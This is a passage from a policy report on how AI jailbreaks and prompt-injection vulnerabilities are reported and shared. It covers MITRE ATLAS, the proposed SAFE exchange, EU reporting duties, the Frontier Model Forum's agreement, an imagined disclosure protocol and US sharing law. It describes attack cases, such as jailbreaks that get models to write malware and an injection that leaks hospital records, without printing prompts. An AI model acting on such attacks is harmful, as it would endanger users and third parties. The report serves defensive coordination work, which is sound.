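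People contribute to the public catalog, but not in large numbers. When Trend Micro submitted its own case study, it counted 31 accepted since 2020. The pace has since picked up. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques from the latest phase of the work. MITRE has moved to monthly updates and produced its first Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis of an emerging incident.

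It is harder to tell whether anyone uses the private exchange. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) lists faster incident sharing as one of four goals for 2025. Cunningham and Dotter's account of what the project achieved doesn't give the number of incidents shared. They thank HCA Healthcare and several banks but not FS-ISAC, which may not have taken part in this phase.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

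On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among its drafters. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the organizations affected, look for recurring failures and recommend defenses. It is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which lets pilots and others report mistakes in confidence.

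The arrangement would be stricter than NASA's for companies that join. They would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would be expected to notify customers within 72 hours. A hospital whose vendor took part might therefore hear about a failing assistant within three days, without waiting for an ISAC to find out.

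*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argued for SAFE because agents' failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because companies rarely publish attacks that failed. Krell is right about signatures, but he overstates the problem, since a customer who can't repair the model can still take away the agent's access to patient records. The drafters seem to agree, since SAFE might publish reference configurations, detection rules and policies that software can apply automatically.

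SAFE would suit the hospital's prompt injection very well, but its fit with jailbreaks is doubtful. Although the proposal covers failures of models and safeguards, a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware has not caused an incident at any customer that SAFE could notify.

Nobody can yet judge SAFE by its results. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation in September, and THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) described SAFE as one of the alliance's active projects. But that month the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

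### National bodies outside the United States

Britain's NCSC runs a free service called Early Warning. An organization registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC tells it if they appear in reports of malicious activity. This works well for infected computers, but the service can't match a model weakness to the organizations at risk because they don't register which AI products they use. In December 2025 the NCSC issued general advice on prompt injection, warning that developers may never be able to prevent it completely and advising them to design systems so that a successful attack does little damage.

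In Japan, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) receives reports of software vulnerabilities, and JPCERT/CC contacts the developers and coordinates publication on a joint website. JPCERT/CC also sends early warnings to operators of critical infrastructure. The reporting scheme covers software products and websites, so it doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks. But IPA also houses Japan's AI Safety Institute, so the people who receive vulnerability reports and the people who study AI models work in the same agency. Britain has to connect two separate organizations, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute.

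Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which includes the national CERT, issued a formal security warning about prompt injection in July 2023. It described the problem as an intrinsic weakness of language models built into other applications, rather than a fault in one product, and advised users to keep a person in control of what the application does. The BSI evidently did not need a CVE identifier or a patch to issue a warning. But a warning about a whole technology can only give general advice, and an organization that followed it would still need to hear about a new attack on its own assistant.

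The national bodies in all three countries can reach organizations that pay no ISAC fees, but they cannot rely on developers to report a weakness to them unless the law requires it.

### Reports required by EU law

The European Union has two laws that require such reports, and neither uses the word jailbreak. This table shows where the duties stood in December 2026:

| Duty | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | In force? |
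|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, makers of software and connected devices | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report later | Since September 11, 2026 |
| AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2, 2025 |
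| AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | The authority of the country where it happened | Normally 15 days, 10 for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk rules largely postponed |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty applies before most of the law does. Manufacturers have until December 2027 to meet the other requirements, such as having a disclosure policy. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available.

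Criminals who used a prompt injection to steal records through the hospital's assistant would probably trigger the duty, if the law covers the assistant. The law covers software on the EU market and the remote services that the software needs to work. A phone app that relies on the developer's hosted model seems to qualify, but a chatbot available only as a website probably does not. The law also exempts medical devices, which have their own rules, so an assistant that helps to diagnose patients could be exempt, although a similar product that only sorts mail would be covered.

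It is less clear whether developers must report jailbreaks. The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the EU's definition of a cyber threat includes harm to people other than the system's users. This is broader than the CVE definition, and a regulator could argue that it covers a jailbreak used to write malware. But the duty to report applies only to "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, which a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. A developer can reply that the criminal had an account and permission to use the service, and only broke its rules. Until a regulator or court decides, developers will probably not report jailbreaks under this law. Good-faith testing of a model does not trigger the duty, though anyone may report a vulnerability voluntarily.

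The AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents, defined as those that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A universal jailbreak that nobody has misused does not meet this definition, however dangerous it is. If criminals used the jailbreak to write malware that shut down a hospital, the developer might have to report its model's part in the attack.

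Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, the developers of these models have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the attack, because malware does not show which model wrote it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

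The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems will add little for AI medical devices. Their makers will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the medical device rules already cover harm to patients. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

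The Cyber Resilience Act also requires a manufacturer to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and how they can protect themselves, in a machine-readable form where appropriate. The AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to give users such a warning. After a jailbreak contributes to an attack on a hospital, the AI Office may have a report within days while other hospitals hear nothing from the developer.

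## Sharing jailbreaks between AI developers

Neither of these EU laws requires a developer to warn its competitors about a jailbreak that may also work on their models. The largest American developers have arranged to do so voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that launched in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing information about AI risks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

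All the Forum's members signed the agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By May 2026 the companies taking part were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can exchange three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does poisoned training data.
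- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A member might share what it knows about the attackers or the servers they use.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with CBRN weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

The last category is probably the most commercially sensitive, because a developer that describes what its unreleased model can do also tells its rivals how far ahead it is.

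The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety. A universal jailbreak that gets models to answer weapons questions clearly qualifies, unlike one that makes a chatbot swear. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the Forum's examples include inputs that mislead a model, but an injection that exposes one company's email may not be dangerous enough to qualify.

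Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, and generating training data to close a known safety gap. A member could therefore train its classifier on a competitor's jailbreak report but not quote it in an advertisement. Compliance would be hard to check from outside because nobody can easily tell what a company's engineers learned from a report.

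The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't explain in its announcements how members send the material, who at each company can open it, or whether a sender can stay anonymous.

### What the members have shared

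By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The repositories are presumably collections of working prompts, which provide much more information than a warning that a problem exists. The Forum also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test datasets for requests that can have a harmless or dangerous purpose, such as some questions about biology. In May it said the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

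This is decent evidence that competitors will give each other real jailbreaks, but little evidence of how quickly they do so. The Forum has not published how many jailbreaks were shared, how many members contributed, how long recipients took to respond, or any fixes that resulted. The February update would also be consistent with each member sending one large file of old jailbreaks a year. Such a file would help a developer train its next model, but would not warn it of an attack in progress.

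CERT/CC's 2025 note on two widely effective jailbreaks had many gaps, but it did give the date each company received its notice. The Forum could publish aggregate figures without embarrassing any one member: the number of cases, the typical time between confirming a jailbreak and warning the other members, and the number of affected models that later passed a retest.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

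The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, and is often legally required. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

Suppose Microsoft learns of a jailbreak that makes several models write malware. If it warns Google before anyone has misused the jailbreak, that is information sharing. If criminals then use the jailbreak to write malware that shuts down a hospital, the developer of the model they used may have to report the incident to the EU's AI Office. The developer responds to the incident by closing the criminals' accounts and updating its classifier. The Forum handles only the sharing. Its slides for a NIST workshop that month, also titled *Information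 Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, state that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

The Forum reasonably worries that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report, which helps explain why it wants separate channels for voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting. But under that separation, sharing a newly discovered jailbreak is entirely voluntary, because no incident has happened yet. A developer could know that a dangerous jailbreak works on five competitors' models and not tell them, without breaking any reporting rule.

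The brief also warns that a member can receive a report and still be unable to act on it. An exchange can overwhelm its members with reports that lack context or priority, or its warnings can miss the people who need them because nobody has the job of receiving them. For jailbreaks, each member needs a named person who can get a classifier changed.

### The companies outside the Forum

In 2025, CERT/CC found a jailbreak called Inception on eight AI services. Five of them (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI) belong to current members of the Forum. If a member had reported Inception only through the Forum, the developers of the other three, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral AI, would not have received the report.

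No Chinese developer is a member of the Forum, including DeepSeek and the developer of Kimi K2.7, the model that could find the same vulnerabilities as Claude Fable 5. Many developers of open-weight models are not members either, although Meta, which has released the weights of its Llama models, is.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced models, and is exploring ways to share with governments. It has not said whether Chinese companies could take part. Trust would be a problem. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) describes how developers, including some in China, systematically query leading American models and train competing systems on the answers, a practice called distillation. An American company that suspects a rival of distilling its models will not want to send that rival prompts that get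 past the models' safeguards.

An information sharing center could still warn DeepSeek about a jailbreak. Some users of DeepSeek's chatbot would use the jailbreak against targets in any country, so American developers have reason to want it fixed. A warning helps less with downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix them.

### What a developer can share

A developer can share part of what it knows about a jailbreak in several ways. These differ in how useful the shared information is to an honest recipient and how much harm a malicious one could do with it.

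| What the sender provides | Use to the recipient | Harm if it leaks | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare warning, such as "a jailbreak of our biology safeguards exists" | Staff can watch for unusual activity, but have nothing to test | Small, though it may encourage attackers to look | The sender's safeguards failed |
| Class of technique | An experienced team can write its own examples | Large if the technique took months to find, small if it is already well known | Which safeguard failed, and roughly why |
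| Full prompts | The team can test its models the same day and train a classifier | Large while any affected model remains unrepaired | The exact requests that got through |
| Test set of many prompts | The team can measure a repair and check later models | Very large, because attackers get many working methods at once | What the sender considers dangerous and how thoroughly it tests |
| Trained classifier | The team may be able to block attacks without training its own | Large, because attackers can practice on a private copy | Much of the sender's policy and engineering |

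Sharing a few full prompts is usually the best choice for a confirmed jailbreak. Peng and colleagues found that a developer can train an effective classifier from very few examples, so five or ten prompts should be enough. The recipient never needs the harmful answers they produced.

Once a developer has trained on a prompt, a good result on that prompt proves very little, so somebody has to keep some test prompts back. If the sender gives the recipient its entire test set, neither company can use it to check whether the recipient's repair works on new prompts. It makes more sense for a trusted tester to hold the set and report only the score.

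Classifiers are the hardest to reuse. OpenAI's newer ones each work with only one model, so Google could not use them. Companies could share a classifier that reads only the text of requests and answers, but it would enforce the sender's rules. If the recipient permits more security research than the sender, the classifier would block customers who had done nothing wrong. If the classifier leaked, attackers could also test thousands of wordings against it on their own computers, without losing an account, and use the successful ones on the sender's product.

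A developer could warn an outsider such as DeepSeek by having a third party run the jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's chatbot and report only the result. DeepSeek would learn, for example, that its biology safeguards failed in 18 of 60 tries. It would have to find the method itself, which could take weeks, but the developer would have revealed almost nothing.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

Every member benefits when the others report jailbreaks, but the burden of each report falls on the company that makes it. Its staff have to write up the jailbreak and answer questions, and competitors learn that its safeguards failed.

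Suppose each of the six members has found one jailbreak, and that sharing a report gives every other member 3 points but takes 5 from the sender. If all six share, each gains 15 points from the others' reports and loses 5, for a net gain of 10. A company that stays silent while the other five share gains 15. A company that shares alone loses 5. Each company is therefore better off staying silent whatever the others do, but if they all stay silent, each gets nothing instead of 10.

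The numbers are invented, and real companies deal with each other repeatedly. The other members could stop sending reports to a company that never contributes, which would then lose 15 points a year to save 5. But they can't tell a company that is hiding a jailbreak from one that hasn't found any. The person who reported the jailbreak could reveal that the company knew about it, but a bounty's nondisclosure agreement may forbid that.

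Equal quotas would not solve this either. A company that tests its models heavily will find more jailbreaks and give more than it receives, while the company with the weakest safeguards may gain the most. A new member might have nothing to share for a year but still badly need the warnings.

Developers have selfish reasons to help each other. Malware that a competitor's model writes can hit their own networks, and a serious attack could bring restrictions on every developer. After the recall of Fable 5, every large developer could see that a rival's jailbreak might soon affect it too.

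The recall also shows the limits of the Forum. Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, and Anthropic had both signed the agreement 15 months earlier. It is unclear whether Amazon used the Forum to tell Anthropic. Either way, the agreement did not visibly help settle how serious the finding was, and an exchange can pass on a jailbreak without giving the two sides any way to agree on its severity.

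A recipient may also prefer not to know about a jailbreak, because of the same legal risk that may discourage companies from answering finders. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that fear of penalties, lawsuits or lost business quickly reduces the value of sharing. The exchange can lower these risks by hiding the sender's name and limiting who sees a report, but it cannot remove them, particularly with only six members who know each other's products well.

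### An illustration: one jailbreak and three developers

The following protocol is an illustration with imaginary companies and test results, and does not describe anything the Forum does. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have joined an exchange with a coordinator and agreed in advance to let its testers use protected accounts on their products. A fourth member, Dogwood, turns out not to need a repair.

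1. **Day 0: Alder confirms the report.** A finder has sent Alder a jailbreak that makes its model write working exploits. It succeeds in 60 of Alder's 200 tries, or 30%, and Alder grades it CJS-3, the second-highest level for hacking jailbreaks.
2. **Day 1: Alder sends a bare warning.** Within 24 hours the coordinator tells every member that a serious jailbreak of hacking safeguards exists and that details may follow. Members make sure that someone will be available to deal with them.
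3. **Days 1 to 3: the coordinator tests the other models.** Alder sends it the prompts over an encrypted channel. The coordinator tries the jailbreak 60 times on each model and succeeds 18 times on Birch's, three times on Cedar's and never on Dogwood's. It records Dogwood's result as "no success in 60 tries."
4. **Day 3: all three developers receive the same notice.** It contains the type of technique, ten prompts and the success rate on the recipient's own model. Only two named people at each company can open it. A 45-day clock starts for all three, so nobody ends up with 17 days, as X did in 2025.
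5. **Day 4: each developer acknowledges the notice.** By day 10 each must have a temporary measure in place, such as a broader classifier or tighter limits on new accounts. Each decides separately whether to restrict or withdraw its model.
6. **Day 24: repairs are due.** Three weeks is about what Anthropic needed for its new Fable 5 classifier. Developers release their repairs as soon as they are ready and don't wait for the others.
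7. **Days 24 to 34: the coordinator retests.** It makes 300 tries on each model, using wordings that it kept out of the notice. Alder's model refuses every time, which puts the remaining success rate below about 1%. Birch's gives in nine times, or 3%. Birch receives those nine prompts and another week, and the coordinator writes new ones for the second retest, which Birch passes.
8. **Day 48: the coordinator publishes.** It names the affected models and gives the date of each successful retest. The method stays private until the jailbreak fails on all three.

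The developers can release fixes on different days because their models are hosted. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the fault, then attack customers of a slower company that used the same code. They can't do this with a hosted classifier because they can't download it. If one of the three had released its weights along with a patch, the coordinator would need to consider a common release date.

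If Cedar never acknowledges the notice, the coordinator calls Cedar's second contact on day 5 and writes to the chief executive on day 7. On day 10 it privately warns the cloud providers that host Cedar's model, since they may be able to put their own filter in front of it. The coordinator also tells CAISI, because the jailbreak helps attackers break into computers. The coordinator keeps testing the jailbreak throughout, since a company may fix a model without replying.

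The public notice on day 48 includes the latest result for Cedar's model and the fact that Cedar did not reply. Customers need to know if the jailbreak still works. If it no longer works, the notice should include that, because Cedar's failure to reply is then much less important.

In later cases, Cedar would receive only warnings, not full prompts, until it named a contact who answered a test message. Cutting it off completely would hurt Cedar's users and anyone else a jailbroken Cedar model could harm. Sending full prompts to a mailbox nobody reads would risk leaks for no benefit.

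The deadlines are debatable, and a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would justify much shorter ones. Members' consent matters more than the deadlines, because if Cedar had never joined, the coordinator would have had to test through an ordinary account, which Cedar might have closed after a few dozen forbidden requests.

### Whether the 2015 Act covers a jailbreak

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows American companies to share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with each other for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. The main provision, the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, also exempts this sharing from antitrust law. Whether the Act helps developers share jailbreaks depends on several linked definitions that Congress wrote for attacks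 on computers.

According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator includes information needed to describe "a method of defeating a security control". Whether a jailbreak fits this description depends on what the safeguard was protecting, because a security control is one that protects against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or the information in it.

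A prompt injection that makes a hospital's AI assistant send out patient records is clearly a cybersecurity problem, because the attacker has defeated a technical control and breached the confidentiality of the hospital's data.

There is a good argument that the Act covers a jailbreak that makes a model write malware. The model's refusal helps protect other people's computers, and the Act refers to "an information system" without requiring it to be the one on which the control runs. The definition of a cybersecurity threat also covers actions taken *through* a system that may lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm one. A court might still find the connection too remote, since a criminal has to use the malware before any computer is harmed.

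A jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent fits these definitions badly, because the weapon harms people while every computer involved keeps working as it should. A company could argue that the jailbreak harms the "security" of the model itself. That word appears in the definition of a threat but not in the definition of a security control, and the argument has the same problem as stretching "integrity" to cover every unwanted answer.

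Under the Act, an action is also not a cybersecurity threat if it "solely involves" breaking a consumer term of service or license. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing an insulting poem has probably only broken such a term, but one who gets it to write working malware has arguably done more. The exclusion may not apply to business accounts, because their terms are not consumer terms.

By the same reasoning, a classifier that blocks hacking requests could count as a defensive measure, but a biology classifier probably could not. The Act's protection therefore looks weakest for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, which are among the Forum's highest priorities. Companies can still share these jailbreaks lawfully, but they have to rely on their contracts and ordinary law.

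This is only an interpretation of the text, and companies have little official guidance. CNAS notes that the Department of Homeland Security updated its guidance on the Act in November 2025 without mentioning AI, and argues that the uncertainty discourages sharing. Michael Daniel, a coauthor of that article, runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wanted Congress to add definitions for problems such as distillation.

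If a jailbreak does qualify, the Act requires a company to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat before sharing it, which matters if the jailbreak comes from a customer's chat logs. The recipient must protect what it receives and respect any lawful limits the sender places on its use. The Forum's list of permitted uses fits well with the requirement to respect the sender's limits.

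The Act does not override contracts or trade secrets, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*. A nondisclosure agreement with one developer would therefore still bind a finder who wanted to warn another. The Act also protects companies from liability for choosing not to take part, and contributing does not entitle a company to anything in return. Members of an exchange who want full access to depend on participation have to write that into their own agreement.

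### The Act's lapses and extensions

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods since:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original ten-year term ended |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress restored the Act through January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | The Act lapsed again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed an extension through September 30, covering the earlier gaps |
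| September 2, 2026 | A stopgap law moved the expiry date to December 11 |

The February law applied retroactively from the original expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. So a company that kept sharing during the gaps regained its protection, but it could not have known at the time that it would.

In early December 2026 the Act was less than a week from expiring. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He accuses the agency CISA of having restricted online speech in the past, and he wants the renewal to limit government pressure over such speech.

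If the Act expires, companies lose its special protection for new exchanges, but sharing jailbreaks does not become illegal, and anything they shared earlier under the Act stays protected. One congressional staffer predicted that a lapse could cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. Daniel, who sees this traffic every day, told Roll Call that he had not noticed much change without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His observation is better evidence than the forecast, but it doesn't show what a long lapse would do, because the Act was in force for most of that time.

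New organizations matter most here because sharing between AI developers is new. A bank with twenty years of experience in its ISAC will probably keep sharing through a short gap, but a small AI company whose lawyers have never approved such an exchange may wait.

### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The US Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 to protect meetings where officials could privately discuss weaknesses with companies that run power grids, pipelines and other essential services. The department abolished the council in March 2025.

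*Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, explains that the 2015 Act protects the exchange of threat indicators, while CIPAC protected joint conversations between several companies and the government. After CIPAC ended, oil and gas leaders refused to give the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group and canceled a meeting, because they no longer knew what they could safely say.

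The loss made it harder to bring developers, hospitals and officials together to discuss what a jailbreak could do, though it had little direct effect on AI developers' ability to send each other prompts. Such a discussion might have been useful in June 2026, when the government and Anthropic described the same jailbreak in completely different terms.

The department announced a replacement that same month, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has councils for individual sectors, regions, problems that affect several sectors, and industries that don't belong to any one sector. The last type could suit AI developers. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray names cloud providers, data center operators and advanced technology firms among the businesses that had no natural place in the old system.

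CIPAC was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a public transparency law, as a CISA (2023) notice renewing its charter shows. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, is exempt too, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents this as a key difference between them. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and quotes Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, who said the government needed to address the legal risks that often stop companies from sharing. ANCHOR-CI also runs for only two years at a time, although DHS can renew it indefinitely.

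CISA now approves the councils, their members and their leaders, whereas industry largely ran the old sector councils itself. CISA's control could help smaller AI companies get a seat that larger rivals would not have offered them. It could also make developers less candid, because the government, which CISA is part of, may restrict their models, as it did with Fable 5.

The administration's AI task force met on November 12 and discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The group also discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no new legal protection.

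### Antitrust

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, so lawyers are wary whenever the largest companies in a market talk in private. Sharing a jailbreak should be fairly easy to defend, because it helps each company make a safer product and need not involve prices, customers or plans.

The 2015 Act's exemption similarly covers threat indicators, defensive measures and help dealing with a threat. It does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up a market, organize a boycott, or exchange customer lists or information about future competitive plans. A developer could therefore tell other developers that its classifier failed and how it fixed the problem. If it also said that the failure would delay its next model until March, it would be discussing a competitive plan.

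A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 shows why companies worry about that difference. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. The allegation doesn't concern the exchange of security information, but three of the four companies take part in the Forum's sharing, and their lawyers will probably look harder at any private meeting about safety.

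This is why Alder, Birch and Cedar in the illustration each decide separately whether to withdraw a model. If they agreed to keep all three offline until everyone had passed a retest, the public might be safer for a few weeks, but customers could say that the companies jointly restricted supply. The coordinator can set a deadline for repairs and publish the results without asking the developers to agree on what they sell.

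The companies' leaders differ on whether they need a change in the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted on the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

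For jailbreaks, guidance from regulators seems a better first step than an antitrust exemption. Regulators could state that developers may exchange prompts, success rates and fixes, including those for biological and chemical jailbreaks, which the 2015 Act probably leaves out. An exemption broad enough to cover every conversation about safety could also protect an agreement to delay products or keep out a smaller rival. But guidance would not stop customers from suing, so developers would still need to avoid discussing launch dates and have a lawyer record what they exchanged.

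## Choosing who coordinates

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange serves only its members, so an outsider who finds a new jailbreak can't report it there, and most deployers will never get information from the exchange. Another organization has to take reports from outsiders, test them on every company's models and decide when to publish. There are four main candidates: the existing ISACs and CERT/CC with more AI expertise, an AI-ISAC led by the US government, an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, and a body run by the developers themselves. The Trump administration has also opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but it handles software bugs, so it isn't a fifth candidate.

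### What happened to the AI-ISAC

Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the national cyber director's office would set up an AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

An "AI-security threat" could be an attacker who uses AI or an attack on an AI system. IT-ISAC took the plan to mean attackers who use AI. Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to warn about both, with examples including sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* likewise describes a channel for threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports. The center was probably meant to cover both, but that inference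 relies on journalists' descriptions, and the plan's wording doesn't make clear whether a jailbreak would count.

The two jobs need different members. A warning about AI-written malware should go to thousands of hospitals and utilities, while a working jailbreak should go only to a handful of developers. A center that sent both to the same members would either leak jailbreaks or keep warnings from the people who need them.

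On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" moving through the government. He mentioned several options but gave no launch date, and said that the balance between government and industry leadership mattered most. He wanted to avoid duplicating existing private groups or designing the center so badly that the industry later set up its own. In early December, 16 months after the action plan, there was no public sign that the center had opened.

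The strongest argument for a government-led center is that it could combine what developers see in their logs with what intelligence agencies know about the attackers, then warn every sector at once. Its main difficulty is getting developers to trust it. In June the government took Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. A developer that finds a similar problem in its new model may hesitate to report it to a center run by the same government.

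### Adding expertise to the existing bodies

IT-ISAC argues that AI-driven attacks don't need a separate ISAC, because phishing and custom malware don't have one. The government can already send any intelligence about these attacks to the existing centers through channels they trust. Those centers also know how a threat would affect their sectors, which a national AI center would have to learn.

This argument is good for attacks that use AI, but it barely applies to weaknesses in the models themselves. Unlike phishing, a jailbroken model has a developer who could fix it. Health-ISAC can help hospitals defend themselves, but it has no obvious way to test a jailbreak on eight companies' chatbots and get all eight companies to respond.

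CERT/CC is the existing body best suited to coordinating reports of vulnerabilities in AI models, and has done it once, with the two jailbreaks of 2025. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that finders, software maintainers and vendors have built decades of trust with it. CERT/CC can also publish reports, so a developer can't bury one by ignoring it. The main objection is that CERT/CC has too few people. It already struggles to find time for ordinary bugs, and would need more analysts as well as specialists in AI models.

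### An independent clearinghouse

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would do for jailbreaks much of what CERT/CC does for software. It would check finders' identities and accept reports all year. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against standards that all the leading developers helped write, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It could also host shared data for training classifiers. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the participating developers.

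A finder would then need to report a jailbreak only once, and no single company would control its grade or publication. The bounty also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's earlier argument that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

The main objection is that the developers would pay the organization that judges them. A company unhappy with a severe grade could threaten to stop contributing, or it could leave, since joining would be voluntary. Multi-year payment commitments would help, as would some money from governments or foundations.

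Identity checks would put off some finders. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* lets people report under a pseudonym. The clearinghouse has good reason to know who receives a bounty or gets access to other people's jailbreaks. But someone who only submits a jailbreak receives nothing dangerous, so the clearinghouse could accept that report under a pseudonym.

Nobody has built the clearinghouse yet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step toward it, but FLARE-AI sends its vulnerability reports to CERT/CC. Funding a jailbreak team at CERT/CC, then adding a bounty and published statistics later, may therefore be the quickest way to get most of what they want.

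### A body run by the developers

Developers have the models, the logs and the engineers who can change a classifier, and the Forum's members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks. A body that developers ran could probably get a confirmed jailbreak to the right engineers faster than any outsider. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who distrust developers' grading of their own models, want the companies to use the Forum's channel heavily and publish how much they use it.

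However, such a body would be judging its own members' failures, which they have reasons to play down. Independent staff would help only a little if the members still controlled the budget and decided which finders to listen to. Developers outside the body might also not be told about vulnerabilities. The body could work well for distributing jailbreaks that someone else has confirmed and graded.

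### Gold Eagle

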